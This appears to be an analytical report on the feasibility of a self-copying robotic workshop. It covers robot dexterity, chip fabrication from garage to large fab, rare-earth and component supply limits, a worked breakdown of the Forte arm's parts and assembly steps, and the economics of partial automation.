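Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks today's humanoids are learning from the wrong data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human skill depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. He cites experiments in which a person with numbed fingertips struggled to pick up and light a match, though they could see it. Videos of people at work don't record what their fingers felt, so Brooks doubts that robots can learn dexterity from them.

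Robots have since done several tasks that seemed to require touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of household challenges for humanoids, including putting a key into a lock and spreading peanut butter, and expected those two to need force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, he says that the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone and that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

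Holson's example weakens the claim that robots need human-like touch for every delicate task, but the method still requires people. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. For a workshop with 500 different assembly tasks, at 300 demonstrations each, people would have to give 150,000 demonstrations. They would only have to do this once, because every copy of the robot could use the same model. Language models may need far less human help, since those in the Artificial Analysis test practised on their own.

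The better results with simple grippers also suggest that copying the human hand may be a mistake, at least for now. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* compares the gripper's 89.6% on precise insertion with the five-fingered hand's 40% on closing a plastic bag. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but Google calls control of many fingers "challenging". A gripper also has fewer motors and cables, so a workshop could make and repair it more easily. IRON's designers instead gave each hand 21 independent movements. He Xiaopeng acknowledges that its hands are still at an early stage.

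Brooks has also been sceptical of language models in robots, telling Greengard in *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Recent results are strong evidence against this. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. In precision tasks, where Playground had measured no progress for a year, the leading model's odds of beating the same older model rose 21-fold in three months.

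Language models still work best when other software handles the details of movement. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a trained controller. In RoboColiseum, all four language models did worse than a specialised model at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring, although newer models have come out since.

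Brooks's argument is strongest where a camera cannot see the contact. A person plugging in a connector behind a housing feels it click, and a person tightening a small screw feels the thread start to slip. A robot could instead use a small camera in the wrist or measure the current in its motors, which rises when a finger meets resistance. These methods are much simpler than skin, but they must keep working in a dirty workshop. In RoboColiseum, noisy or partly blocked images lowered the scores of all four models. IRON has more than 1,500 touch points, about as many as one or two human fingertips. Gasgoo lists their main locations as the arms, hips and legs, where they help the robot avoid hurting people but won't help it seat a connector.

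### Batteries, wear and repair

A robot that works all day also has to stay charged and in good condition. IRON can charge itself, and twenty minutes of charging gives it an hour and a half of work. It could therefore work 82% of the time, or almost 20 hours a day. The lost time is small, and a robot that stays at one bench could avoid it by plugging into the wall.

The battery would wear out faster than in ordinary use. Working in this pattern, IRON would charge 13 times a day. If each charge used one full cycle and the battery lasted 2,000 cycles, it would need replacing after about five months. XPeng plans to use solid-state batteries, which may last longer, but a workshop that could not make them would depend on regular deliveries.

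Much less is known about how long the rest of the robot lasts, because most humanoids have not worked long enough to show it. The eight-hour run at Siemens is too short to show whether gears wear out or cables break after a million bends. 创业最前线's *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026) lists what XPeng still has to demonstrate, including how long the robots run without a fault, how often people have to take over, how quickly the robots recover and what maintenance costs.

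Robots can also create work for the people they are supposed to relieve. Greengard describes Japanese care homes where staff ended up looking after the robots as well as the patients, and usually stopped using the robots within days.

The number of moving parts makes humanoids particularly demanding. IRON has 76 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. Suppose the mechanism behind each one lasts 20,000 working hours on average, which would be respectable for a machine. Then something in the robot would fail every 263 hours:

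20,000 ÷ 76 ≈ 263 hours, or about 13 days at 20 hours a day

A group of 100 such robots would have seven or eight failures a day. If a second robot needed 40 hours for each repair, the group would spend about 15% of its working time on its own maintenance. If a repair took 263 hours, the robots would have no time left to make anything. A simple arm with six joints and a gripper would fail about a tenth as often, so a few of these arms would suit a workshop without people better than a group of humanoids, for jobs the arms can do.

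## Chips, magnets and other inputs a small workshop cannot make

Robots and machine tools contain chips, magnets and bearings that specialised industries make. A workshop might buy its inputs for different reasons. Some, like helium, are scarce in nature. Others consist of common elements, but only a few firms can make them. Advanced chips are the extreme case, and a small workshop could not afford to make a modern processor. Many other inputs, such as argon and simple bearings, are just cheaper to buy, though a workshop could make them itself at a much higher cost.

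### From quartz to processor

Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust, so the raw material for chips isn't rare. Heating quartz with carbon in a furnace produces silicon that is about 98–99% pure. Chemical plants turn this silicon into a gas, distil the gas and deposit solid silicon from it that has no more than about one foreign atom per billion. Wafer makers melt the purified silicon in a quartz crucible, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a single large crystal. They saw it into thin discs, called wafers, and polish them.

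A chip plant builds circuits on the wafer in layers. For a typical layer, machines add a film, coat it with light-sensitive photoresist and project a pattern onto it. A chemical developer washes away part of the photoresist. Etching then removes the film in the gaps, or a beam of charged atoms changes how well the silicon there conducts. The machines strip the remaining photoresist, clean the wafer and measure the result. After the last layer, other machines test the chips, cut them apart and seal them in packages.

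Making a chip takes 500 to 1,500 steps, according to *Semiconductor Processing*, an unsigned online guide. The magazine *Silicon Chip* reports an average of 11–13 weeks from growing the crystal to finishing an advanced chip. An average plant takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer, according to *Semiconductor Fabs II*, so these chips probably have about 50 to 90 layers. With so many steps, each must be extremely reliable. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one wafer in 1,000, only 37% of the wafers would survive.

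The machine that projects the patterns is the hardest to replace. Chip makers use extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of these machines. *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab* (2023), a presentation by the university project Hacker Fab, gives the price of one as $300 million. Each machine weighs more than 150 tonnes, which is more than NASA's entire lunar factory. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make nearly all the machines for coarser patterns.

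NASA's allowance of 7 tonnes for making chips looks very low by comparison, though the lunar factory would have needed much simpler chips. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, the figure came from a personal communication, not from a design.

Building a whole chip plant can take about 6,000 construction workers and 9 million metres of cable, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Terafab, a plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Austin, could cost up to $119 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*.

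### What people do in a chip plant

Software already makes most of the routine decisions in a modern chip plant. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, by an engineer at a less advanced plant, follows a batch of 25 wafers through production. Before the control system sends the batch to a free furnace, it checks that the furnace has passed its recent tests for thickness, particles and contamination, and that its settings match a stored list. It then selects the program for the furnace to run.

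If the film seems too thick afterwards, a good system automatically measures it again. The engineer estimates that this delays the batch by two hours, compared with four if a person has to do it. The system can also use measurements from one step to adjust the next, and send three wafers through as a test before processing the other 22.

People mainly work on the machines themselves. In one of the engineer's examples, a technician opens a machine with a faulty lift, finds a part that sticks at the end of its travel, and replaces it and two others of the same type. In another, a component has lost power, so the technician checks the circuit breakers, lets air into the vacuum chamber and fits a new component. The engineer thinks good programmers could automate almost anything in a chip plant. That is plausible for decisions, but opening a vacuum chamber would also require a robot.

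Suppose a plant has 1,000 machines and somebody has to open each one once a week. That is about 143 interventions a day, or one every ten minutes. If each takes four hours, the plant needs about 71 technicians a day for this work alone.

Robots have started to take over some inspection and maintenance work in chip plants. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, the Taiwanese chip maker UMC describes a successful trial of robots on inspection rounds, and the equipment maker Lam Research says it has installed a maintenance robot in a customer's plant. But Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's plant in Austin, calls fitting a rubber sealing ring or driving a screw "still a significant challenge". Robots have since become better at precise insertion, but they still often fail to screw in a light bulb. A mistake would also be more expensive in a chip plant, where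 a few stray particles can ruin a wafer.

Samsung aims to run its chip plants without people by 2030, according to Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage*. The industry's preparations suggest this will be difficult. *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*, by the industry's trade association SEMI, describes a group that is starting with robots that deliver spare parts and hopes to move on to fully automated maintenance. SEMI is also surveying companies to find out how ready they are, according to Shim's *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*.

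### Chips from a garage

Much simpler chips don't need a plant like this. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, then in high school, made a chip with six transistors in his garage. The process used four patterns and 66 steps and took twelve hours, according to Hackaday's *More details on that first home made lithographically produced IC* (2018). The chip was an amplifier, and he used similar transistors in a guitar pedal and a blinking light.

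As a university student, Zeloof made a chip with 100 transistors. His *Second IC* says the gates, which switch the transistors on and off, were 10 micrometres long, as in Intel's 4004. He put 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon, as a set of test chips rather than a single circuit. He concluded that impure chemicals and homemade equipment, without a cleanroom, are enough to make very good transistors.

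Zeloof avoided one of the hardest steps by buying wafers that already had the two layers needed for the gates. Depositing one of these layers normally requires silane, a toxic and explosive gas. He bought 25 wafers on eBay for $45. They have enough area for about 65,000 chips the size of the 4004, so a small workshop could store a lifetime's supply. Photoresist was harder to get because suppliers would not ship it to a home. He tried to make a type that Kodak had developed in the 1950s, but did not finish.

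Making thousands of transistors that all work is much harder than making a few good ones. Zeloof knew that at least one of his first 15 chips worked completely. If it was the only one and faults occurred at random, the chance *p* that a single transistor worked was:

*p*¹⁰⁰ = 1/15, so *p* ≈ 97.3%

At that rate, a processor with 2,300 transistors would almost never work. To get four working processors out of five, he would have to reduce faults to about one transistor in 10,000. His actual fault rate may have been lower, since he had not finished testing the chips.

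Hacker Fab, which began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, is developing equipment that other groups can copy. Its early laboratory cost $70,000 and covered about 56 square metres. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes a $3,000 machine that projects patterns with details as small as 2 micrometres. Students have used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with 5-micrometre gates, and two other universities have built copies.

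The machine exposes an area of 1.04 by 0.58 millimetres in eight seconds. Its largest sample, one centimetre square, would take about 166 exposures, or 22 minutes per layer plus the time to move between them. That is fast enough for a workshop that needs only a few chips, but the software can't yet align a new layer automatically when the pattern needs several exposures.

The main obstacle to closure is that the machine contains chips far more advanced than any it can make. It forms the pattern with a projector chip containing about two million tiny mirrors, and the projector kit is often out of stock. The camera, lenses, light source, motors, microcontroller and photoresist also come from outside. A workshop could replace the mirror chip with fixed masks, as early chip makers did, but it would have to make a new set for every design.

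Japan's Minimal Fab is a more professional version of the same idea. Its machines process 12.5-millimetre wafers that travel in sealed containers, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reports that an engineer from the Japanese space agency used it to make a working chip with about 1,000 transistors. The chip could store four bits and pass them along. The equipment maker Yokogawa later produced a similar chip in which all roughly 1,000 transistors worked. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* puts the initial investment at a few hundred million to several billion yen, or very roughly $2 million to $30 million.

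JAXA calls the equipment completely automatic, but the engineer still had to operate a series of machines. AIST, the Japanese research institute that developed the process, sells access to its line. At the higher of the two rates in its price list, *クリエイティブミニマルファブ（CMF）2026年度単価表* (2026), each step costs 12,000 yen if customers operate the machines themselves and 24,000 yen if AIST staff do. The containers are all the same size, so a robot could probably carry them between machines.

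Zeloof has since co-founded a company with the chip designer Jim Keller. The company, first called Atomic Semi and now Fab2, plans to mass-produce small chip plants. Tom's Hardware reports that Fab2 makes its own pumps, valves, gas lines, vacuum chambers and lithography machines, whereas most chip makers buy theirs. This makes it the most interesting of these projects for closure. But it has around 84 employees, and full closure would require its plants to make the chips that control their own machines. Tom's Hardware also says that Zeloof's garage chips had features of roughly 300 nanometres, but the transistors he describes were more than 30 times as large.

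Fab2 draws patterns with a beam of electrons, which is slow:

writing time = area × required charge per unit of area ÷ beam current

If the photoresist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the beam carries 10 nanoamps, writing one square centimetre takes 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours. A ten-layer chip of that size would take more than a day. That would be too slow for a company that sells millions of chips, but a workshop could accept it.

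| Project | Gate length | Largest circuit | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeloof | 10 micrometres | 100 transistors | Coated wafers, photoresist, other chemicals |
| Hacker Fab | 5 micrometres | Individual transistors | Projector, camera, lenses, motors, control chips, photoresist |
| Minimal Fab | Not given | About 1,000 transistors | Wafers and chemicals; its users also buy the machines |
| Fab2 | Not given | Not given | Materials and control chips, presumably |

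*Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp* (Hamamoto, Ura and colleagues) reports that Minimal Fab has also verified circuits of 1,000 gates. If these are logic gates, which usually need four or more transistors each, the circuits would have more transistors than the 4004.

### What such chips could control

A circuit with 1,000 transistors could count a motor's steps, run a fixed sequence or stop a machine when a part reaches a switch. A cabinet of relays could do the same work, but Zeloof's transistors switch in less than 10 nanoseconds, about 100,000 times as fast as a relay.

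A few thousand transistors are enough for a programmable computer. Silicon Chip lists the 6502 processor of 1975 with 4,528 transistors and 8-micrometre features. In the early 1980s, hobbyists controlled small robot arms with home computers that used this processor. The 6502 could run a stepper motor or a simple brushed motor, but it would struggle with the rapid calculations that keep the brushless motors in modern robot joints turning smoothly.

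Memory would be a bigger problem than the processor. Fast memory usually takes six transistors per bit, so one kilobyte needs about 49,000 transistors, more than ten times as many as the 6502. University laboratories can make circuits that large. KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, has a process with one-micrometre transistor gates that fits about 2,500 logic gates into a square millimetre. A chip seven millimetres square would have room for more than 120,000 logic gates, enough for a simple modern microcontroller and a little memory. Each production run in KTH's professional cleanroom takes about two months.

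None of these chips could run a large AI model. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and uses each of them once to produce a word fragment. It then has to do about 100 billion multiplications per fragment. A 6502 running at a million cycles per second needs about 150 cycles for a small multiplication:

100 billion × 150 ÷ 1 million = 15 million seconds, or about 174 days per word fragment

A million processors that shared the work perfectly would need 15 seconds, but they would also have to store the model. At one byte per parameter, the model is 800 billion bits. The most compact common memory uses one transistor per bit, and KTH's process fits roughly 10,000 transistors into a square millimetre. The memory would therefore cover 80 square metres of silicon, or about 650,000 of Minimal Fab's wafers. A workshop might eventually control its motors with homemade chips, but the AI that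 plans its work would have to run on processors from a large plant.

### Rare-earth magnets

The other inputs are easier to replace than advanced processors, but for different reasons:

| Input | Main sources | Why a workshop buys it | Poorer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnets | China, Japan | Few firms refine the elements | Ferrite magnets, or motors without magnets |
| Precision bearings | Sweden, Germany, Japan, China | Cheaper to buy | Bronze or plastic sleeves |
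| Precision robot gears | Japan, China | Few firms make them well | Ordinary gears with more play |
| Laser diodes and fibres | United States, Germany, China | Few firms can make them | A gas laser, or milling |
| High-purity quartz | North Carolina | Scarce in nature | Synthetic quartz glass |
| Argon | Air | Cheaper to buy | Nitrogen, for many steels |
| Helium | Natural gas in the United States, Qatar, Algeria and Russia | Scarce in nature | Argon or hydrogen, for some uses |

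Most robot joints use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is more common in the Earth's crust than lead, but it occurs with other rare earths that react almost identically. A refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of stages, each separating the elements only slightly. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

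Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence to sell seven rare earths abroad. These include dysprosium and terbium, which magnet makers add to magnets that have to withstand heat, but not neodymium. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them after talks with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirement remains in force.

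A small workshop could get around this by stockpiling. If each motor contains 50 grams of magnets, 100 kilograms is enough for 2,000 motors. Magnets keep for decades when stored cool and dry. But a workshop that doubled its capacity every few months would soon use up its stock.

The cheapest substitute for neodymium magnets is ferrite, a ceramic made of iron oxide and strontium or barium. Its magnetic field is about a third as strong, so the same motor produces about a third of the torque. Tripling the current would restore the torque, but the coils would produce nine times as much heat, because heat rises with the square of the current. Making the motor about three times as long would be better. Samarium-cobalt magnets are much closer in strength to neodymium ones, but samarium is also on China's licence list.

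Induction motors need no permanent magnets. The changing magnetic field of the outer coils creates currents in metal bars in the rotor, and these currents make the rotor magnetic. These motors contain only steel, copper or aluminium, and insulation, and factories have used them for more than a century. They are heavier than motors with neodymium magnets and, in small sizes, usually waste more electricity. The extra weight hardly matters in a pump or a milling machine, but it does in a robot arm, because each joint has to lift the motors further along the arm.

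### Bearings and gears

A ball bearing contains only hardened steel and a little grease, but the balls must be round to within a fraction of a micrometre. Manufacturers roll them between grooved plates with an abrasive, which wears down the high spots first, so the balls become more accurate than the machine that makes them. The rings are harder to make because they need a grinder with a very accurate spindle, and that spindle needs good bearings. A workshop could use a few bought bearings to make more, but each would cost far more than the dollar or so that a small one sells for.

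Sleeves of bronze or plastic are much easier to make, but they add friction. Suppose a robot joint carries 500 newtons on a shaft with a radius of one centimetre:

friction torque = friction coefficient × load × shaft radius

A lightly greased sleeve with a friction coefficient of 0.1 resists turning with a torque of 0.5 newton-metres, compared with 0.0075 for a ball bearing with a coefficient of 0.0015. The sleeve's friction equals 17% of the torque needed to hold one kilogram at the end of a 30-centimetre arm. It also makes slow, precise movements jerky.

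Gears are a bigger problem for robot arms. Many arms use strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel cup flexes as it turns, so that its teeth mesh with those of a rigid ring. These gears can reduce a motor's speed a hundredfold with almost no play. The cup has to bend millions of times without cracking, which takes very good steel, heat treatment and machining.

Ordinary gears have more play, and a long arm magnifies it. One arcminute of play, a sixtieth of a degree, lets the tip of a 70-centimetre arm move by 0.2 millimetres. Fifteen arcminutes lets it move by 3 millimetres, which is too much for inserting a connector. A spring or a second motor can remove most of the play by pressing the teeth together, and a camera near the gripper can correct part of the remaining error.

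The NASA appendix advises designers to specify no greater accuracy than a part needs. This is good advice for a workshop without suppliers, because conveyors and feeders can run on sleeve bearings and rough gears, saving the precise bearings for the spindles and arms that make other parts.

### Laser optics

A metal printer's laser is harder to make than its lenses and mirrors are to shape. The laser's diodes usually contain gallium arsenide and have to be made in a specialised chip plant, and its glass fibre contains ytterbium. Amateur astronomers already polish telescope mirrors by hand as accurately as the printer's lenses and mirrors need to be shaped.

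China has suspended export controls covering five rare earths, including ytterbium, until 10 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a ban on selling gallium to the United States is suspended until 27 January, although sales to military users are still banned. The suspended ban also covers superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, which a workshop might need for grinding wheels and wire-drawing dies.

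A carbon dioxide laser doesn't need the diodes or the fibre, because it produces its beam with an electric discharge in a tube of gas. Hobbyists have built small ones. It turns perhaps a tenth of its electricity into light, compared with around a third or more for a fibre laser, and most metals reflect much of its infrared beam. The gas mixture usually contains helium, which the workshop would have to buy. The workshop could make most parts without a laser, by milling them or building them up with an electric arc.

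### Quartz, argon and helium

Ordinary quartz is common, but the crucibles used to grow silicon crystals require quartz with very few impurities. Most of it comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane stopped the mines for several weeks in 2024, but crucible makers had stocks. Manufacturers can also make very pure quartz glass from silicon compounds, but it is more expensive.

Another method avoids the crucible by using a coil to melt a narrow zone of a silicon rod. The coil moves along the rod, leaving a single crystal behind. Companies already use this method for some power electronics. It can't produce the large wafers that big chip plants prefer, but a plant like Minimal Fab needs only small ones. Both methods start with purified silicon, so a workshop would still need a chemical plant or a stock of wafers.

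Metal printers and silicon furnaces use argon as an inert gas. Air is 0.93% argon, so a plant must process about 107 cubic metres of air for each cubic metre of argon. The plant cools the air until it liquefies, then separates the gases by their boiling points. Argon and oxygen boil only three degrees apart, so the separating column must be tall, but the technology is old and the raw material is free. Nitrogen is easier to produce and works for many steels, though not for titanium, which reacts with it.

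Helium is much rarer. Air contains only about five parts per million of helium, so producing a cubic metre would require 190,000 cubic metres of air even with perfect recovery. Producers extract it from the few natural gas fields that contain enough. Large chip plants use helium to find leaks and to cool wafers, and nothing else works as well for cooling a wafer in a vacuum. A simpler chip line can do without it, and Zeloof's list of process chemicals does not include it.

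## One robot arm followed through all the steps

A robot arm contains plastic and metal parts, motors, bearings, circuit boards and chips, so making one uses most of the processes and inputs that a self-copying workshop would need. *Strong, Accurate, and Low-Cost Robot Manipulator* (Chebly, Little and colleagues, 2025) describes Forte, a six-jointed desktop arm from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It weighs 3.5 kilograms, reaches 47 centimetres, lifts 0.63 kilograms and costs $212.40 in materials. The parts list gives the quantity and price of every part, including the nuts, for a batch of 25 arms.

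The AR4, designed by Chris Annin, is better known and lifts three times as much. But suppliers sell most of it in kits, and the kit prices don't separate the parts a workshop could make from those it couldn't.

### Sorting 271 parts

A workshop with a plastic 3D printer, a small lathe and equipment for soldering circuit boards can print Forte's structure and turn the screws, nuts and threaded inserts from metal rod. It can also solder bought chips onto boards for the controller and the motor drivers. It has to buy the six stepper motors, which turn in small fixed steps. Plastic or bronze sleeves could replace the ball bearings, and printed gears could replace the belts and steel cables, but the arm would be less precise.

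| Group | Parts | Count | Mass | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or machine on site | Printed parts, screws, nuts, washers, inserts, cable fittings | 228 (84%) | 1.18 kg (30%) | $35.61 (17%) |
| Assemble on site from bought components | Controller and six motor drivers | 7 (3%) | 0.45 kg (11%) | $19.40 (9%) |
| Must be bought | Six motors | 6 (2%) | 2.00 kg (51%) | $68.10 (32%) |
| Could be replaced by a cruder version | Bearings, belts, cables | 30 (11%) | 0.32 kg (8%) | $89.29 (42%) |
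| Total | | 271 | 3.95 kg | $212.40 |

The prices and quantities of bought parts come from the parts list, divided by 25. The list gives 1,080 grams of plastic, including supports. It doesn't give the number of printed parts, which is assumed to be 40. The other masses are estimates: 0.7 kilograms for each of the two large motors, 0.15 for each of the four small ones, and 0.45 for the electronics, on top of the arm's 3.5 kilograms. Each circuit board counts as one part.

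The workshop's own share is 84%, 30% or 17%, depending on the measure. The 84% is by count and is the least reliable figure, because most of the parts counted are tiny fittings. If the workshop bought these fittings, its share would fall to 15% by count but only from 30% to 27% by mass. All three figures leave out the filament and metal rod that the workshop would still buy as feedstock.

The list has no gripper, power supply or wiring, so a working arm would depend more on bought parts. Students in Sri Lanka built a more complete system, the NeuralNexus arm, for $1,512, including a camera and a small computer, according to Perera, Priyadarshana and colleagues (2026) in *Reproducible Vision-Guided 6-DOF Robotic Manipulator with a Mixed Stepper-Driver Architecture*. They ordered the circuit boards from JLCPCB and paid local firms for laser cutting and machining.

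The AR4 would have higher closure by mass than Forte. Open Source Ecology's *AR4 Robot Arm* gives 12.25 kilograms for the arm and 5.6 for its enclosure. StepperOnline's *Upgraded AR4 Robot Complete Electric Package* lists the motors, drivers and power supply at 6.3 kilograms including packaging, so they make up at most 35% of the combined mass. Much of the rest is aluminium, which a workshop with a mill could cut. But the AR4 needs the same kinds of bought parts as Forte, so its heavier frame raises closure by mass without making it less dependent on suppliers.

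Evidence on cruder parts is mixed. In *PAROL6*, Petar Crnjak says that printed gearboxes flexed and made the precision of an earlier arm "terrible", so he switched to bought metal ones. Herbst, Suppelt and colleagues (2025), in *HELENE*, also bought metal gearboxes for their arm, because plastic gears wear and develop play. However, the robot in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) uses printed cycloidal gearboxes, which spread the load over many contact points, so printed gears can evidently work if the design suits plastic. Most of a joint's cost is still in other parts, though. In that robot, the printed parts account for about $4 of each large actuator's $188.

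### Three hundred small jobs

Making one Forte from printed parts and bought components takes about 300 manual actions:

| Job | Actions | Could a robot of today do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying the print plate, changing spools | 12 | Yes |
| Removing supports | 20 | Sometimes, because the shapes vary |
| Pressing in threaded inserts | 83 | Yes, with a feeder and a heated tip |
| Pressing in bearings | 25 | Yes, with a press |
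| Placing motors and circuit boards | 13 | Yes |
| Fitting screws, nuts and washers | 102 | Yes, at a purpose-built station |
| Fitting belts and steel cables | 11 | Not reliably |
| Connecting wires | 30 | Not reliably |
| Testing, adjusting and repairing | 10 | Software can run the tests, but robots can rarely make the repairs |
| Total | 306 | |

This count assumes the workshop buys its screws and finished circuit boards. It also assumes four printed parts per plate, two spools of filament, supports on half the parts, three actions for each cable, 30 wire connections, and ten tests or repairs per arm. The other numbers follow from the parts list. Counting visits instead of actions would lower the total to 13 interventions, 12 at the printer and one long session in which one person could do everything after printing.

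The arm described by Herbst and colleagues is about the same size as Forte and provides a rough check on the total. It takes five days of printing, one hour of preparing electronics, eight hours of assembly, and two hours of software setup and calibration. If Forte also took 11 hours of manual work, its 306 actions would average a little over two minutes each, which seems reasonable.

A robot could do about five-sixths of the actions if it also managed the supports. The remaining 51 are slower than average. Each steel cable has to pass through a printed pulley, wind around it several times and end up at the right tension. In HELENE, the wires run inside the arm, and somebody has to install them in a fixed order because later parts block access. If the 51 difficult actions take five minutes each, they take up more than four of the 11 hours, or 39%.

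The robot can still fail at steps marked "Yes" in the table. At 99% success per action, it would fail about three times on each arm. Forte would also be the wrong robot for the job, because it can lift only 0.63 kilograms, even without a gripper, and its own large motors probably weigh about 0.7. The AR4 could lift them, as could NeuralNexus, which carries two kilograms.

Faults are harder to plan for. On their new controller board, the NeuralNexus students found three damaged pins and had to reroute the signals, in one case by soldering on a wire. A stationary joint seemed to jump by up to 72 degrees in either direction because the software had averaged error codes with real measurements. Another joint turned only half as far as it should because the software used the wrong number of steps per turn. An AI system could probably find the two software faults from the data, but repairing the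 board would also take a robot that can solder.

Buying more finished parts reduces the manual work. XLeRobot's *Bill of Material* gives an assembly time of about an hour and a half for two SO-101 arms, a popular low-cost design. Each joint uses a bought servo that combines a motor, gears, a sensor and electronics. A workshop that made its own servos would need fewer inputs but would have to do, or automate, all the work of making them.

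### Two limits

Automation raises output per worker even if people still do part of the work. Suppose each arm originally takes *L* hours of labour, and automation leaves a fraction *h* of that. A worker with *H* hours could make *H*/*L* arms before and *H*/(*hL*) afterwards, so:

increase in output per worker = 1/*h*

If people still do 39% of the work, each worker makes 2.6 times as many arms. If they do only 5%, each worker makes 20 times as many. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year could then make about 3,270 arms instead of 164, provided there are enough machines to keep up.

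But whether *h* is 39% or 5%, the system still stops at the first manual step after people leave. If Forte's ten print plates took five days, as HELENE's parts do, the printer would stop within 12 hours of the last visit. A robot that emptied the plates would keep it printing until the filament ran out, but the printed parts would pile up before the next manual step.

The second limit comes from vitamin parts. If a workshop holds *S* of them in stock and each copy uses *v*, it can make at most:

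number of copies = *S*/*v*

A stock of 6,000 motors is enough for 1,000 Fortes. Faster machines only use it up sooner. Starting from one arm, a system with doubling time *T* reaches the limit after:

time = *T* × log₂(1 + *S*/*v*)

With 6,000 motors, the number of arms can double every week for about ten weeks, or every day for about ten days. Twice as many motors would allow only about one more doubling.

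When there are several kinds of vitamin part, the one with the smallest *S*/*v* sets the limit. With 6,000 motors but only 900 controllers, the workshop could make 900 arms. So replacing Forte's bearings, belts and cables, which make up 42% of the price, would not help much, because the motors and electronics would still end growth at the same point.

Repairs lower the limit further. If each arm needs five replacement motors over its life, the same stock supports 6,000 ÷ (6 + 5) = 545 arms. Reusing motors from scrapped arms would recover part of the loss.

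On Earth, a stockpile could still last a long time. The motors and electronics for one Forte cost $87.50 at the batch price, so a million sets would cost $87.5 million, which a company could afford, and weigh about 2,450 tonnes. A million sets would allow 20 doublings from a single arm, but the 21st would need another million. Stockpiles are therefore much more useful for keeping a fixed number of machines running than for sustaining exponential growth.

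### What the cases share

In all the automated plants and laboratories described so far, people still load the material, deal with unusual faults and repair the machines. Loading is the easiest of these jobs to automate because it is repetitive, and repair is the hardest because the machine may be in a state that nobody planned for. All of the plants and laboratories also buy electronics, including the chip plants, whose equipment runs on chips from other plants.

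The differences explain why success in one case may not carry over to a small workshop:

| Case | Usual scale | Variety | Typical cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Large, with combined orders | Many patterns on flat panels | One board |
| Metal printing | Single parts or small batches | Almost any shape | Hours or days of printing |
| Cloud laboratory | Many small samples | Many liquids in one kind of plate | One well, which the laboratory can repeat |
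| Lights-out factory | Thousands of similar parts | Narrow | A few parts, or a night's output if nobody notices |
| Robot assembly line | Hundreds of robots a month or more | One or two designs | Rework or a damaged component |
| Chip plant | Very large | Many circuits on one size of wafer | Weeks of work on a wafer |
| Self-copying workshop | A few of each part | Hundreds of different parts | Possibly a part it cannot replace |

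The workshop has the hardest combination, with small numbers, high variety and expensive mistakes, although it can usually afford to work slowly.

Robot parts also have no standard format like a laboratory's well plates. A workshop could create one by clamping every part to the same kind of pallet, so that its robots would always grip the pallet. A person or a robot would still have to clamp each part to its pallet and remove it for assembly.

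### Why firms stop before the last few percent

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a choice of degree. In their model, a firm picks the accuracy of an AI system to minimise the sum of two costs:

total cost = wages for the work left to people + cost of the AI system

More accurate AI systems leave less work for people, but each further gain in accuracy takes more data and computing power than the last, and so costs more. Automating part of a task and leaving the rest to a person is often the cheapest choice.

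A simplified example shows how this works for a robot arm. Suppose a company makes 1,000 arms a year, each with 11 hours of labour at $25 an hour, and its automation equipment lasts four years. Total wages over that time are $1.1 million. Halving the labour costs $50,000 the first time, and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before:

| Human share after halving | Cost of this halving | Wages saved at 1,000 arms a year | Wages saved at 10,000 arms a year |
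|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $550,000 | $5,500,000 |
| 25% | $100,000 | $275,000 | $2,750,000 |
| 12.5% | $200,000 | $137,500 | $1,375,000 |
| 6.25% | $400,000 | $68,750 | $687,500 |
| 3.1% | $800,000 | $34,375 | $343,750 |

The smaller company stops at 25% because the third halving costs more than it saves. The larger one continues to 6.25%. Neither has a reason to remove the last person, even if the technology to do so exists.

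Li and colleagues applied their model to tasks that computer vision could take over in the United States. For firms that develop their own systems, about 11% of these tasks, measured by pay, were worth automating, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when many firms used the same system and split its development cost. Identical workshops that shared their software would have the same advantage.

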